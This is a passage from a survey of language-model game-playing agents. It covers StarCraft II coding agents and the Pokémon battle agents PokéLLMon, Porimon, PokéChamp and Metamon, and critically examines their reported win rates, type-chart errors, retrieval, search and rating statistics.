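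The full system won all four of its games at levels 5 to 7, including two at level 7, at an average cost of $3.71 per game. It lost its one game at level 8. Four wins in four games are compatible with a true win rate as low as 47%. The list of options also improved between the two versions, so not all of the improvement is due to the planner.

Scripts handled the fighting in these games. In 105 separate battles, the same two models controlled individual units, and the game waited for each decision. Even with a plan from GPT-6, they won only 7, and JEV alone won 3.

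### Compiled Agency: a program that plays without the model

In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) use a coding agent, meaning a language model that writes, runs and edits code by itself, to develop a game-playing program before the match. The program then plays without calling any model.

The agent starts with a description of the game, a raw interface and an empty file. For StarCraft II, it gets no bot library such as python-sc2, so it has to write the code for placing buildings and fighting battles too. It can play practice games and revise its program between them for as long as it chooses. Its feedback is the results and game states from those games, plus whatever its own code records. It never sees the final exam, which is 16 games on maps and random seeds not used in practice.

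In one session, the agent noticed that a win had taken 46,824 of the 48,000 time steps allowed. It ran the game again with extra logging and found that its army had no record of any enemy buildings and was wandering around the map. It added a systematic search by several squads, and the next win took 67% fewer steps. The program later won 14 of its 16 exam games.

An agent can also investigate well and still write a bad program. In Civilization, one agent lost five newly built settlers. It blamed enemy attacks and built escorts twice, until it found a log line showing that the game had disbanded the settlers for lack of food. It corrected the rule and confirmed the fix, but its finished program won only 2 of 16 games.

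Huang and Xiao's collection includes 15 other small games, but their main results cover three: StarCraft II, an open-source version of Civilization, and a dungeon game. The dungeon game is unpublished, so no model could have learned its rules from training text, and a practice run takes only seconds. The table gives the average share of exam games won or dungeons cleared. A dash means there is no result to compare.

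| Model that wrote the program | StarCraft II, level 7 | StarCraft II, level 10 | Civilization, normal difficulty, one opponent | Dungeon game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | – | – | 39% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 59% | 0% | 5% | 85% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92% | 69% | 100% | 98% |

These gains can be credited to the models more clearly than any others in StarCraft II, because no human wrote scripts or tactical rules for them or trained them on StarCraft replays. However, the Claude and GPT models used different coding tools, which may explain some of the gap between them, and their general training data probably included code from public StarCraft bots.

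Results depended on practice as well as on the model. In the dungeon game, programs that a model wrote in one attempt, without playing, cleared at most 27% of dungeons on average. Access to the game added 10 to 78 percentage points, depending on the model.

The agents were less careful about testing. Most dungeon-game sessions ended without a test on any new seed, so a program could do better on the practice games than on the exam. When Huang and Xiao gave Fable 5 fresh test games partway through, the share of dungeons its final programs cleared rose by 12.4 percentage points, and results improved in all nine completed comparisons. The same change had no measurable effect on Opus 5, which was already close to a perfect score. In StarCraft II, one Astra session had a program after 12 minutes that won all 16 exam games, but the agent kept editing and delivered one that won 12.

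This method avoids the delay problem during the match because the model does all its slow reasoning beforehand, and the program can react at ordinary software speed. However, the model cannot respond to situations its program does not cover. Astra's programs for level 7 won at most one of six games at level 10, while its best program for level 10 won 59 of 60 games across all ten levels.

This setup also changes what it means for the model to play. In JEV-Star, the models choose the strategy and actions during the match. Voyager stores programs but still calls GPT-4 for each new task. Here the model's role is closer to that of a chess engine's programmer. A win is evidence that the model can learn a game by experiment and turn the lessons into reliable code, but it is little evidence of how the model would judge an unfamiliar position during a game.

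The strongest opponent any of these systems has beaten is level 10, the highest cheating level. HIMA, with its trained specialists and scripted fighting, won 8 of 50 games against it in its best matchup. Astra's three programs each played it 16 times and won 16, 5 and 12 games. Each session produced a different program, so the 48 games are only three trials of the method, and a fourth program might do as badly as the one that won five.

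TStarBots, a 2018 project without a language model, had already beaten the cheating levels, including level 10. Strong human players, whom AlphaStar faced in 2019, would be a harder test because they would look for weaknesses in a fixed program.

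## PokéLLMon: feedback and retrieval against false type knowledge

A Pokémon battle lasts about 19 turns, with one choice per turn, so a model that gets a type matchup wrong can lose one of its six Pokémon before the mistake becomes apparent. One false belief about a unit may do little harm in a StarCraft II match, which involves hundreds of decisions. Hu and colleagues designed PokéLLMon around this problem in early 2024. They measured how well three models knew the type chart, then gave GPT-4 feedback, retrieved facts and a voting step, testing it after each addition.

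### Testing the type chart

The test covered all 324 pairings of an attacking type with a defending type. For each pairing, LLaMA-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose A for double damage, B for normal damage, C for half damage or D for no damage. The table shows GPT-4's answers.

| Correct answer | Answered double | Answered normal | Answered half | Answered none | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double (51 pairings) | 37 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 73% |
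| Normal (204) | 0 | 185 | 17 | 2 | 91% |
| Half (61) | 3 | 24 | 32 | 2 | 52% |
| None (8) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 100% |

Hu and colleagues give GPT-4's accuracy as 84%, but the counts add up to 262 correct answers out of 324, or 81%. Even 81% overstates how well GPT-4 knows the type relations, because an attack does normal damage in 204 of the pairings, and a model that always answered B (normal damage) would score 63%. On the other 120 pairings, GPT-4 got 77 right, or 64%. It did worst on attacks that do half damage, getting 32 of the 61 right and mistaking 24 of the other 29 for normal ones. In eight cases it reversed the relation, answering half for double or double for half.

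The other two models scored below the 63% they would have got by always answering "normal". LLaMA-2 got 57% and answered "normal" for 278 pairings. GPT-3.5 got 20% and answered "half", which was option C, for 298 pairings (92%). It may favor the letter C, in which case it may have known more than its score suggests. Shuffling the order of the answers would test this.

The models then played against a heuristic bot, which uses fixed rules to weigh the strength of each move, both sides' stats and the type chart. GPT-4 won 26% of 100 battles, LLaMA-2 won 8% of 200 and GPT-3.5 won 4% of 100. A program that always used its most powerful move, whatever its type, won about 10%. So the two models that did badly on the type chart played no better than a rule that ignores types. Three models are too few to establish a correlation, but the order is what one would expect if type knowledge mattered.

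An accuracy of 81% also leads to errors often in battle, because a player has to judge several type pairings at once. If the model has four moves of different types and judges each one correctly 81% of the time, independently, it judges all four correctly only 43% of the time. Many targets have two types, which doubles the number of pairings. The model also has to compare its reserve Pokémon with the opponent's before deciding whether to switch.

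### From a wrong matchup to a lost Pokémon

Hu and colleagues saw GPT-4 send grass-type Pokémon to face fire-types, which is one of the worst choices a player can make. The damage formula shows how much it costs. Karten, Nguyen and Jin (2025), in *PokéChamp*, a later battle agent, give it in this form:

damage = ((2/5 · level + 2) · power · A/D / 50 + 2) · modifiers

Here A is the attacker's attack stat and D is the defender's defense stat. The modifiers include the type multiplier and a 50% bonus when the attack has the same type as its user.

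Take Hu and colleagues' two example Pokémon. Charizard is at level 87 with an attack of 293, and Venusaur has 364 health and a defense of 328. Fire Blast has a power of 120 in this example. The real game uses separate stats for moves like Fire Blast, but the example lists only one attack stat and one defense stat for each Pokémon, so the calculation uses those:

damage = ((0.4 · 87 + 2) · 120 · 293/328 / 50 + 2) · 1.5 · 2 ≈ 243

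Fire Blast removes two-thirds of Venusaur's health. The game randomly lowers each attack's damage by up to 15%, but two hits are still enough to make Venusaur faint.

Charizard is faster, so Venusaur gets only one attack in between. Suppose the model wrongly thinks grass beats fire, so it keeps Venusaur in and uses Giga Drain, a grass move. Charizard is fire and flying, and each type halves grass damage, so the attack does about 23 damage out of Charizard's 319 health. Sludge Bomb, a poison move that Venusaur also has, would have done about 108. A water-type with Venusaur's stats would have taken only 61 damage from Fire Blast. The model loses Venusaur because of one false belief, and Charizard is almost unharmed.

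### Feedback from earlier turns

Without feedback, GPT-4 could repeat a useless move for several turns. In one battle, it used Crabhammer, a water attack, against an opposing Toxicroak whose Dry Skin ability cancels damage from water moves. A person watching the game would have seen the word "Immune" and tried something else, even without knowing about Dry Skin. The message was not in GPT-4's prompt, so GPT-4 chose Crabhammer again. The opponent used those turns to triple Toxicroak's attack and went on to win.

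PokéLLMon's software adds four kinds of feedback on earlier turns to the prompt:

- how each Pokémon's health changed, which shows how much damage an attack really did
- whether an attack was super-effective, ineffective or had no effect
- which Pokémon moved first, a rough guide to speed, since the opponent's exact stats are hidden
- what else the moves did, such as raising a stat, restoring health or causing a burn

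With this feedback, the agent began to change its decisions. In one battle, it used the psychic move Psyshock, and after the feedback showed that the attack had done no damage, it switched to another Pokémon on the next turn.

Hu and colleagues call the method in-context reinforcement learning, but it is much closer to Voyager's use of chat messages than to AlphaStar's training. The feedback affects GPT-4 only while it is in the prompt, so the agent starts the next battle with the same false type knowledge.

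Feedback also comes too late to prevent some mistakes. In the Venusaur example, the first feedback would arrive after Venusaur had lost two-thirds of its health. Switching at that point would save Venusaur for later, but its replacement would take the next attack. Hu and colleagues therefore added a step that gives the model the facts before it chooses.

### Facts from the Pokédex

PokéLLMon's second remedy, knowledge-augmented generation, is a form of retrieval. The software writes out the type relations for the Pokémon in the battle, looks up what their moves and abilities do, and supplies both to the model.

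The earlier prompts named every Pokémon's types but left GPT-4 to work out the consequences, which the new prompts state directly. Hu and colleagues give an example that wrongly describes Charizard as "weak to the fire-type moves". Charizard takes half damage from fire, and the same paper elsewhere correctly calls it vulnerable to water. The error is probably in the paper and not in the software, but it shows how easily false type knowledge gets into text about Pokémon, including text that models learn from.

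The effect descriptions come from Bulbapedia, a fan-maintained Pokémon encyclopedia. The game has 919 moves, and their names often don't make their effects clear. Dragon Dance raises the user's attack and speed, while Haze cancels both sides' stat changes. In one battle, the agent's Klefki, a steel-type, faced a Rhydon with the ground attack Earthquake, which is strong against steel. The usual response is to switch to another Pokémon, but the agent chose Magnet Rise, which makes its user float and protects it from ground attacks for five turns. Earthquake then had no effect.

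Supplying the type relations corrects the model's false type knowledge and saves it from having to combine several pairings itself. The experiments do not separate these effects, so the gain from retrieval cannot be attributed entirely to removing hallucinations.

Models can also get type matchups wrong when the prompt includes type information. In AWS's *Five LLMs battled Pokemon: Claude Opus was super effective*, a developer describes running several models against each other with a similar prompt. A published sample of the prompt lists the attack types that do double, half or no damage to the opposing Oranguru. The models still made errors, such as claiming that Arcanine, a fire-type, was immune to psychic attacks and trying to poison a steel-type with Toxic, which does not work. The developer concluded that more context does not always help and that a tool for battle calculations would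 be more useful.

More recent models also choose moves imperfectly. In *Large Language Models as Pokémon Battle Agents* (Jain, Jain and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash with step-by-step reasoning turned on picked moves that fit the type matchup in 78% of its decisions, in a simplified game with three Pokémon on each side. This figure does not measure knowledge alone, because a move with no type advantage can be the better choice, for example when it is more accurate and the target has little health left.

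### What each addition was worth

In the third remedy, consistent action generation, the software sends GPT-4 the same prompt three times and plays the most common answer. Hu and colleagues compared this with chain-of-thought prompting, in which GPT-4 writes an analysis of the situation before choosing, and tree-of-thought prompting, in which it proposes three actions and then picks the best one itself.

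Every version played 100 battles against the heuristic bot. The table compares the feedback version with GPT-4 alone, the three retrieval versions with the feedback-only version, and the last three versions with the one that has feedback and all the retrieved facts. The last column gives a 95% confidence interval for each change, calculated from the win rates.

| Version | Wins in 100 | Change | Probable range of the change |
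|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 26 | – | – |
| With feedback | 36 | +10 | −3 to +23 |
| With feedback and effect descriptions | 40 | +4 | −9 to +17 |
| With feedback and type relations | 55 | +19 | +5 to +33 |
| With feedback and both kinds of facts | 58 | +22 | +9 to +35 |
| All of the above, chain of thought | 54 | −4 | −18 to +10 |
| All of the above, tree of thought | 60 | +2 | −12 to +16 |
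| All of the above, three answers and a vote | 64 | +6 | −7 to +19 |

Retrieval is the only one of the three remedies with a clear effect. Its 22-point gain is more than three times the standard error, and the type relations account for nearly all of it. The effect descriptions may help a little, but a four-point difference is too small to detect in 100 battles. The agent used the descriptions well in the Klefki example, but one battle is not enough to establish how often it did so.

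The gain from feedback is plausible but uncertain. If feedback did nothing, a difference at least as large as that between 26 and 36 wins would occur by chance about one time in eight. An 80% chance of detecting a true ten-point gain would require about 330 battles per version. Detecting the gain from voting would require about 1,000, and each battle with voting would need three times as many calls to the model.

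Hu and colleagues also added the parts in a fixed order and never tested the finished agent without feedback. Once the prompt states the type relations and the effect of each ability, much of the feedback repeats information already there. For example, GPT-4 could have learned about the problem with Crabhammer in advance from the description of Dry Skin. Feedback might therefore add less than ten points in the full version.

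Later evidence suggests that information about earlier turns does help. In *Porimon*, Zhuo, Pan and colleagues (2026) rebuilt PokéLLMon with the newer model GPT-5.6 Luna and played 500 battles between each pair of versions. The version that received the last ten turns was significantly better than the one that received five. This makes it less likely that the 2024 gain was pure luck, though it does not show how much feedback helps compared with none.

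### Panic switching

The chain-of-thought results surprised Hu and colleagues, since writing out the reasoning usually helps language models. They report a six-point fall in win rate, but their table shows a four-point fall, from 58% to 54%, which could easily be chance. The change in how the agent played is better supported.

Against a strong opponent, the agent with chain of thought tended to switch Pokémon several turns in a row, which Hu and colleagues call panic switching. A switch uses up the turn, so the opponent can attack or raise its stats unopposed. One switch is often worthwhile because the incoming Pokémon may resist the opponent's attacks, but a second switch straight afterwards loses whatever the first one gained.

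In one battle, the agent switched on three consecutive turns, starting on turn 8. The opponent used those turns to raise its Pokémon's attack to four times the normal level and then quickly defeated the agent's whole team.

The researchers measured how often this happened with three rates: the share of turns on which the agent chose to switch, the share of those switches that came right after another switch, and the share of those switches that came within two turns of another.

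| Version | Turns with a switch | Switches right after a switch | Switches within two turns of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 17.1% | 6.2% | 23.0% |
| Chain of thought | 26.2% | 10.8% | 34.2% |
| Tree of thought | 19.7% | 5.9% | 23.1% |
| Three answers and a vote | 16.0% | 2.0% | 19.9% |

The percentages correspond to about 20 back-to-back switches in 100 battles with direct answers, 56 with chain of thought and 6 with voting. These differences are larger than chance would normally produce, but panic switching was still only occasional. If an agent switched at random on 26% of turns, 26% of its switches would come right after another one, compared with only 11% for the agent with chain of thought. That agent made about one such switch every two battles, so the small effect on the win rate is not surprising.

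The written analyses suggest why reasoning made the problem worse. In one, GPT-4 noted that the opposing Drapion had doubled its attack and could knock out the slower Doublade in one hit, and concluded that it should switch to Entei. Each step is reasonable if the player considers only the current turn. But Drapion keeps its higher attack after the switch, so the same argument applies to Entei on the next turn, when Drapion may be even stronger. GPT-4 did not account for the fact that switching gives the opponent another free turn.

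Hu and colleagues compare this to people who overthink under stress. The analyses do focus on danger, but the same pattern can come, without any emotion, from a model that reasons about one turn at a time and gives too little weight to the drawbacks of switching.

Voting helps when switching is a minority answer. Suppose each answer recommends a switch with probability *q*, independently, and there are only two options, to switch or to stay. At least two of the three answers recommend switching with probability

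3*q*² − 2*q*³

If *q* is 20%, this is about 10%, so the vote halves the number of switches. If *q* is 60%, it is about 65%, so the vote makes a switch slightly more likely. Voting therefore removes occasional bad answers but cannot correct a mistake that the model makes most of the time. This fits the table, where the agent switched almost as often with voting as without it, but back-to-back switches fell by two-thirds, presumably because most of them came from unusual answers.

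The developer who wrote for AWS saw panic switching in models other than GPT-4, again when the opponent was strong or had raised its stats. Karten and colleagues' agent counts excessive switching as a negative when it evaluates a position. It is unclear whether step-by-step reasoning still makes panic switching worse. GPT-4 was not trained to reason before answering, as many models now are, and Zhuo and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna with its reasoning turned off to save money.

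### Battles against people

On January 25 and 26, 2024, the full agent played random battles on Pokémon Showdown's public ladder, the ranked competition in which the site chooses the opponents. In random battles, the site gives both players random teams, so the agent did not have to design one. The agent won 51 of 105 battles, or 48.6%. It also won 28 of 50 battles, or 56%, against one invited player. This player had more than 15 years of experience with Pokémon games, and Hu and colleagues describe the player's ability as average.

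The samples are small enough that the agent's true win rate could be anywhere from 39% to 58% on the ladder, and from 42% to 70% against the invited player. Fifty battles against one person are also weak evidence of how the agent would do against others.

With retrieval, the agent seldom chose an ineffective move in the recorded battles, and in one it defeated the opponent's entire team with a single Pokémon by choosing a suitable attack for each target. It also used an attrition strategy, poisoning the opposing Pokémon so that it lost health every turn and repeatedly healing its own with Recover until the poisoned one fainted.

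PokéLLMon did poorly when human opponents used attrition themselves. It won 3 of the 16 ladder battles (19%) in which the opponent relied on attrition, and 48 of the other 89 (54%). With only 16 battles, the true win rate against attrition could be between about 4% and 46%, but it is very likely lower than the rate in the other battles. Some of the gap may come from how the battles were sorted, since a player who is already ahead has more opportunity to play defensively and heal. The attrition battles lasted 34 turns on average, compared with 16 for the rest.

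Recover restores half of a Pokémon's health, so an attack that removes 40% per turn will never wear down an opponent that heals every time. A player can break this defense by first raising a Pokémon's attack over a few turns. If the same attack then removes 80%, two hits in a row are enough, because Recover restores only 50% between them. The preparation turns do no damage, and PokéLLMon chooses each action without a plan carried over from earlier turns, so it tends to go for damage now instead. Poisoning and healing are easier for it because each step brings an immediate benefit.

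A second weakness was that experienced players could anticipate the agent's moves. In one battle, the agent's Zygarde could use one enhanced attack. The opponent had just lost a Pokémon and sent in Kyurem, a dragon-type that takes double damage from dragon attacks. The agent used the enhanced attack as a dragon move, but the opponent had expected this and switched to Tapu Bulu, which is immune to dragon attacks, so the attack did nothing.

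The agent's type knowledge was correct, but it mistakenly assumed that Kyurem would stay. Suppose a safer move would do half as much damage to whichever Pokémon was on the field as the dragon move would do to Kyurem. The dragon move would then be better only if the chance of Kyurem staying was above 50%, and a player who has sent a vulnerable Pokémon into an obvious attack often plans to withdraw it. Retrieval can't supply this judgment, because an encyclopedia doesn't list what a particular opponent will do next.

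### What "human parity" can mean

Hu and colleagues conclude that PokéLLMon is the first language-model agent to reach human parity in a tactical battle game. Their main evidence is its 49% win rate on the ladder. But according to *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers*, the paper on an agent called Metamon, the ladder's matchmaking pulls most players' win rates towards 50%, so the 49% may not mean that PokéLLMon plays as well as the average player.

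The mechanism follows from how Elo ratings work. A player with rating R is expected to beat an opponent with rating R′ with probability

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R′ − R)/400))

After each battle, the system raises the winner's rating and lowers the loser's, with larger changes for more surprising results. An agent 200 points weaker than its first opponents wins about 24% of those battles. Its rating falls, and the site pairs it with weaker players until its rating matches its strength and it wins about half its battles. An agent 200 points stronger than its first opponents would rise until it also won about half. The difference in strength between the two agents therefore shows up in their ratings and hardly at all in their win rates.

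The paper therefore recommends reporting a rating or a statistic called GXE, which estimates the chance of beating a randomly drawn player. Hu and colleagues reported neither. The agent's 105 battles probably include some played before its rating settled, which makes the 49% win rate even harder to interpret.

The same problem affects the other human benchmark in the PokéLLMon paper. People beat the heuristic bot in about 60% of 254 battles, and Hu and colleagues treat this as the human level, which the full agent exceeded with 64%. But those battles also took place on the ladder, where the site chose the bot's opponents. Stronger players would presumably have beaten it more often. The four-point difference is also well within sampling error.

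PokéLLMon's results also depend on the type of battle. Random battles attract more casual players than formats in which people design their own teams, according to the Metamon paper. When its researchers ran PokéLLMon with GPT-4o on the game's early generations, where battles are much longer, it was not competitive. Karten and colleagues, also using GPT-4o, ran it against a rule-based bot in a modern format with custom teams. It won 40% of its battles, and 60% when both sides had the same team and a special mechanic was switched off. Both figures are rough because they played as few as 25 battles per pairing.

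The ladder result does rule out very poor play, because an agent far weaker than most people would run out of weaker opponents and keep losing. GPT-4 without help might be such an agent, since it won 26% of its battles against a bot that people usually beat. PokéLLMon also held its own against one experienced player. "Human parity" can therefore mean that PokéLLMon could compete with ordinary players of random battles in early 2024, though its place in the rankings is unknown. The results do not show that it would beat half of all players, and its record against attrition suggests that people who played it repeatedly would soon have learned how to win.

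## Calculators, search and memory in later Pokémon battle agents

PokéLLMon gave GPT-4 the type relations, but GPT-4 still had to estimate damage, chose one turn at a time and kept nothing from one battle to the next. Later agents addressed these limits with a damage calculator, a search through possible turns and a store of finished battles. The calculator and the search seem to have improved play, but there is not yet clear evidence that the store helps.

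### Porimon's calculator

Porimon, which Zhuo and colleagues presented in September 2026, keeps most of PokéLLMon's design, including the log of recent turns and the retrieved type relations. It also looks up the abilities and held items of every Pokémon seen so far. For each available move, it queries a damage calculator from Smogon, a community of competitive players.

The calculator returns a range because each attack's damage varies randomly. For the earlier example of Charizard's Fire Blast against Venusaur, the range would be about 207 to 243 points out of Venusaur's 364. This shows that Venusaur would survive one hit but not two, so the model doesn't have to do any arithmetic. The range already includes the type multiplier, so a mistake about the type chart does less harm. Porimon calculates damage only for its own attacks, so the model still has to estimate what the opponent could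 do in return.

### Retrieving similar battles

After each battle, the model reads the last 12,000 characters of the log. It writes a summary, tactical lessons and a score for how much each Pokémon mattered, and the software stores these along with both teams' line-ups. Once the store holds ten battles, the software finds the three most similar to the current one and adds their summaries and lessons to the prompt.

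The software first compares individual Pokémon. It describes each one with a list of numbers *v* (its base stats and remaining health) and a set of labels *S* (its types, ability and status). The similarity of two Pokémon *p* and *q* is

w(p, q) = α · e^(−‖v_p − v_q‖) + (1 − α) · |S_p ∩ S_q| / |S_p ∪ S_q|

The first term is 1 when the numbers are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The second is the fraction of all the distinct labels on the two Pokémon that they have in common. Charizard (fire, flying, Blaze) and Moltres (fire, flying, Pressure) have two of four labels in common, so the second term is 0.5 if neither has a status condition. The weight α sets the balance between the two terms.

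To compare teams *A* and *B*, the software matches each Pokémon in *A* with its closest counterpart in *B* and averages the results. It then repeats this from *B* to *A* and takes the mean:

D(A, B) = (1/|A|) · Σ_a max_b w(a, b)

S(A, B) = ½ · (D(A, B) + D(B, A))

A stored battle's final score depends 30% on how similar the agent's team in that battle is to its current team, and 70% on how similar the two opponents' teams are. A second version gives more weight to the Pokémon that the model scored as important.

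The first term may contribute very little. Zhuo and colleagues do not say whether they rescale the stats, and with raw stats a difference of only ten points would give e^(−10), which is practically zero. That might be why no value of α did significantly better than another.

### What 15,000 battles showed

The experiment covered 30 pairings of agents, with 500 battles per pairing. All the language-model agents used GPT-5.6 Luna with reasoning turned off, and they played random battles on a local server. Memories started empty for each pairing, so agents could not carry over lessons from other opponents.

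To combine the results, Zhuo and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every player one strength rating β. The chance that player *i* beats player *j* depends only on the difference between their ratings:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β_i − β_j)))

Two players with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning, and a computer finds the ratings that make the observed results most probable. This is the Elo formula on another scale, where one unit of β equals about 174 Elo points. It can compare players who have never met through their common opponents.

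A single rating per player cannot capture a bad matchup, so no set of ratings closely fits all the results of a tournament that Jain and colleagues ran. Grok 4 Fast beat both Claude 4.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3 10–0 but lost 2–8 to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which beat the other two by only 7–3 and 6–4.

Comparing many agents also produces false positives, since about one in twenty tests of identical agents passes the usual 5% threshold by chance. Zhuo and colleagues therefore applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. The table converts their rating differences into win chances.

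| Comparison | Rating difference | Chance of winning | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every tuned agent over the rule-based bot | at least 0.499 | at least 62% | yes |
| Porimon with memory over PokéLLMon | 0.196 | 55% | yes |
| Porimon with weighted memory over PokéLLMon | 0.180 | 54% | yes |
| Porimon with the extra facts over Porimon without them | 0.062 | 52% | no |
| Porimon with memory over Porimon without it | 0.080 | 52% | no |
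| Porimon with weighted memory over Porimon without it | 0.063 | 52% | no |

Porimon is better than PokéLLMon by only about 34 Elo points. This margin is the sum of several steps, each too small to confirm. If memory adds 0.080 and the extra facts add 0.062, other differences between the two agents account for the remaining 0.054 or so.

Evidence is mixed on whether the extra facts, including the calculator's results, help Porimon. In a separate tournament between three versions of the agent, the full version significantly beat the version without these facts, with a corrected p-value of about 0.0004. That would correspond to winning roughly 58% of 500 battles. Zhuo and colleagues suggest that the main tournament did not confirm this result because of chance or the different number of tests. A true win rate of around 55% would be consistent with both tournaments' results.

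The third version kept the extra facts but dropped the type relations and move descriptions that PokéLLMon also retrieves. It did not do significantly worse than the full version, perhaps because the damage figures already reflect the type relations.

The case for memory is weaker. According to the paper's naming scheme, the version without memory kept the default window of five past turns, while the versions with memory used ten. The longer window had significantly improved PokéLLMon, so it alone could explain the small gain. Confirming a true win rate of 52% would take about 4,900 battles between two versions, nearly ten times as many as each pair played.

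Random battles also make this kind of memory harder to use, because the teams are different every time and even the most similar stored battle may not be very similar. The software also selects battles without checking whether their lessons were useful. The Minecraft agents that gained from stored experience faced obstacles that recurred from task to task, such as a missing crafting table.

*PokéAI* (2025), which describes an agent for Pokémon Red, reports a more favorable result, but from a single trial. The developers wrote into the agent's memory that a level 5 Squirtle had lost to a level 8 Pikachu. The agent, using a level 6 Squirtle, then met a level 9 Pikachu, recalled the defeat and ran away. This shows that a model can use a relevant memory, but the developers had chosen the memory to fit the test.

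### PokéChamp: looking ahead before choosing

PokéChamp, by Karten and colleagues, uses a language model inside a search, a program that compares possible future turns. The model proposes a few actions for its own side, predicts a few likely replies from the opponent, and scores the resulting positions.

The prompt for the first job lists how many turns each move would need to knock out the opposing Pokémon, and how many the opponent's moves would need in return. The software adds the calculator's best move and a switch that a rule-based bot recommends. A local simulator then plays out each pair of choices, using average results in place of random ones and usage statistics to estimate the opponent's hidden stats. After a fixed number of turns the search stops, and the model scores the position, for example by how many Pokémon each side has left. With *V* as that score, a search one turn deep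 chooses

a* = argmax_a min_b V(a, b)

This is the action *a* with the best result if the opponent picks the most damaging reply *b*. In the Kyurem trick that wasted PokéLLMon's dragon attack, for example, suppose a dragon attack scores 100 if Kyurem stays and 0 if it switches out, while a safer attack scores 50 either way. The worst case is 0 for the dragon attack and 50 for the safer one, so the search chooses the safer attack, provided the model lists the switch among the likely replies.

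On records of human battles, the model's top guess matched the opponent's choice only 13% to 16% of the time and the player's own choice 26% to 30% of the time. Random guessing would have matched the opponent's choice less than 1% of the time.

The table shows results against Abyssal, a rule-based bot, with at least 25 battles per pairing. GPT-4o is the May 2024 version.

| Agent | Custom teams, 2024 format | Random teams |
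|---|---|---|
| PokéChamp with GPT-4o | 84% | 70% |
| PokéChamp with Llama 3.1 8B | 56% | 64% |
| PokéLLMon with GPT-4o | 40% | 56% |
| One-step calculator, no language model | 44% | 44% |

With custom teams, the simple calculator did about as well as GPT-4o inside PokéLLMon. PokéChamp with GPT-4o did far better than the calculator, so the model helped once it had search. The small Llama model's lead over the calculator could be due to chance.

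PokéChamp's best-known result is its 76% win rate against PokéLLMon when both used GPT-4o. If that was 19 wins in 25 battles, the true rate could be between about 55% and 91%. PokéChamp was therefore very probably the stronger agent, but the size of its lead is uncertain. PokéChamp with Llama won 64% of its battles against PokéLLMon with GPT-4o, which is compatible with the two being equally strong.

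A larger test also suggests that the calculations help. In 1,000 scenarios with one Pokémon on each side, PokéChamp won 86% and PokéLLMon 76%. Switching is impossible in these scenarios, and Karten and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the one-step lookahead.

The search also made PokéChamp slow. Players on Pokémon Showdown have 150 seconds for the whole match, plus up to 15 seconds a turn. In September 2024, PokéChamp lost about a third of its ladder games by running out of time. It won 76% of the others, or about half of all its games, and its rating passed 1300 after 50 games. Karten and colleagues estimate that without the timeouts it would have reached 1300 to 1500, which is in the top 30% to 10% of players. But the timeouts held its rating down, so its opponents were probably weaker than those it would have faced at that level.

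A faster version, tested in March 2025, often skipped the search and reached only 1150 to 1310. Karten and colleagues suspect that the popular teams had changed since the model was trained. The shorter search could also be the cause, and this test can't distinguish the two explanations.

Like PokéLLMon, PokéChamp was weak against patient opponents, because its short search missed benefits that take many turns to build up. In one battle, it kept using Focus Blast, a Fighting-type move, while the opponent alternated between two Pokémon that resist it. People who knew they were playing PokéChamp learned to exploit this.

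### Does reasoning help?

Jain and colleagues concluded in December 2025 that step-by-step reasoning is necessary for competent play. But in 2024, Hu and colleagues had found that chain-of-thought prompting lowered GPT-4's win rate by four points.

Jain and colleagues report that turning off reasoning in Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro lowered the win rate by 15% and the share of moves that fit the type matchup by 35%. But their table shows that with reasoning off, Flash won 62% of its games and Pro 71%, compared with 18% for a player that moved at random. Both models played competently without reasoning, so calling it a "prerequisite" is too strong. The paper also gives 62% as Flash's win rate with reasoning on, so the size of the gain is unclear.

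The two tests differed in ways that could change the effect of reasoning:

- Gemini 2.5 learned to reason before answering during its training, whereas GPT-4 reasoned only because the prompt asked it to.
- Jain and colleagues gave the model the whole type chart and left it to find the relevant entries. PokéLLMon's software had already picked them out, so reasoning had less left to do.
- Jain and colleagues' simplified game, with smaller teams and at most three moves each, leaves less room for a long series of switches.

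The results may not conflict. Jain and colleagues played 50 battles per setting, so their 15-point gain has a margin of error of about 19 points either way. Hu and colleagues' four-point loss has a margin of about 14 points. A true effect anywhere between a four-point loss and a ten-point gain would fit both results.

*A Multi-Agent Pokemon Tournament for Evaluating Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Yashwanth and C, 2025) reports a knockout tournament in which o4-mini beat o3, another reasoning model, in the final. Each round was a single match, and the models chose their own teams. o4-mini picked several of the most powerful legendary Pokémon, which most of the other models did not, so its win may owe more to its team than to its reasoning. Rerunning Porimon with reasoning on and off, over the same 500 battles per pairing, would test the effect of reasoning much better.

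### Specialists without a language model

Metamon takes the approach closest to AlphaStar's. Its developers trained neural networks on records of human battles and used no language model, search or calculator. The records on Pokémon Showdown show each battle as a spectator sees it, with neither team fully visible. *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers* describes how the software rebuilds what each player knew on every turn. It replays the battle, notes what each side reveals and fills in the rest from usage statistics. This produced about 950,000 sequences from 475,000 battles in the game's first four generations.

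The simplest way to use these records is to train a network to predict the human player's next action, but the network then also copies the mistakes of the many weak players. Metamon's best agents therefore also learn to estimate how much each action helps to win, and imitate a human choice only when it looks better than the network's usual play. Networks trained with such estimates clearly beat those that only imitated.

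The agents then played each other to produce more training data. When they used realistic teams, the new agent became much better at beating its predecessor but did not improve consistently against people. Its developers concluded from the replays that it was playing as if every opponent were the older agent. Deliberately unusual teams worked better, because the agent could tell those games apart from games against people.

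The largest agent trained only on human records had a GXE of 41% to 58%, depending on the generation. Agents that also trained on the unusual games reached 64% to 80%, which placed them among the top 10% of active players. Each agent played at least 400 ladder battles. Unlike PokéLLMon's 49% win rate, GXE corrects for matchmaking.

The old generations are also harder for simple programs. A rule-based bot won 28 of 60 ladder battles in modern random battles, but only 16 of 75 in the first generation with custom teams. Metamon struggles with unfamiliar play, and in long battles against rare teams it can start making nonsensical choices.

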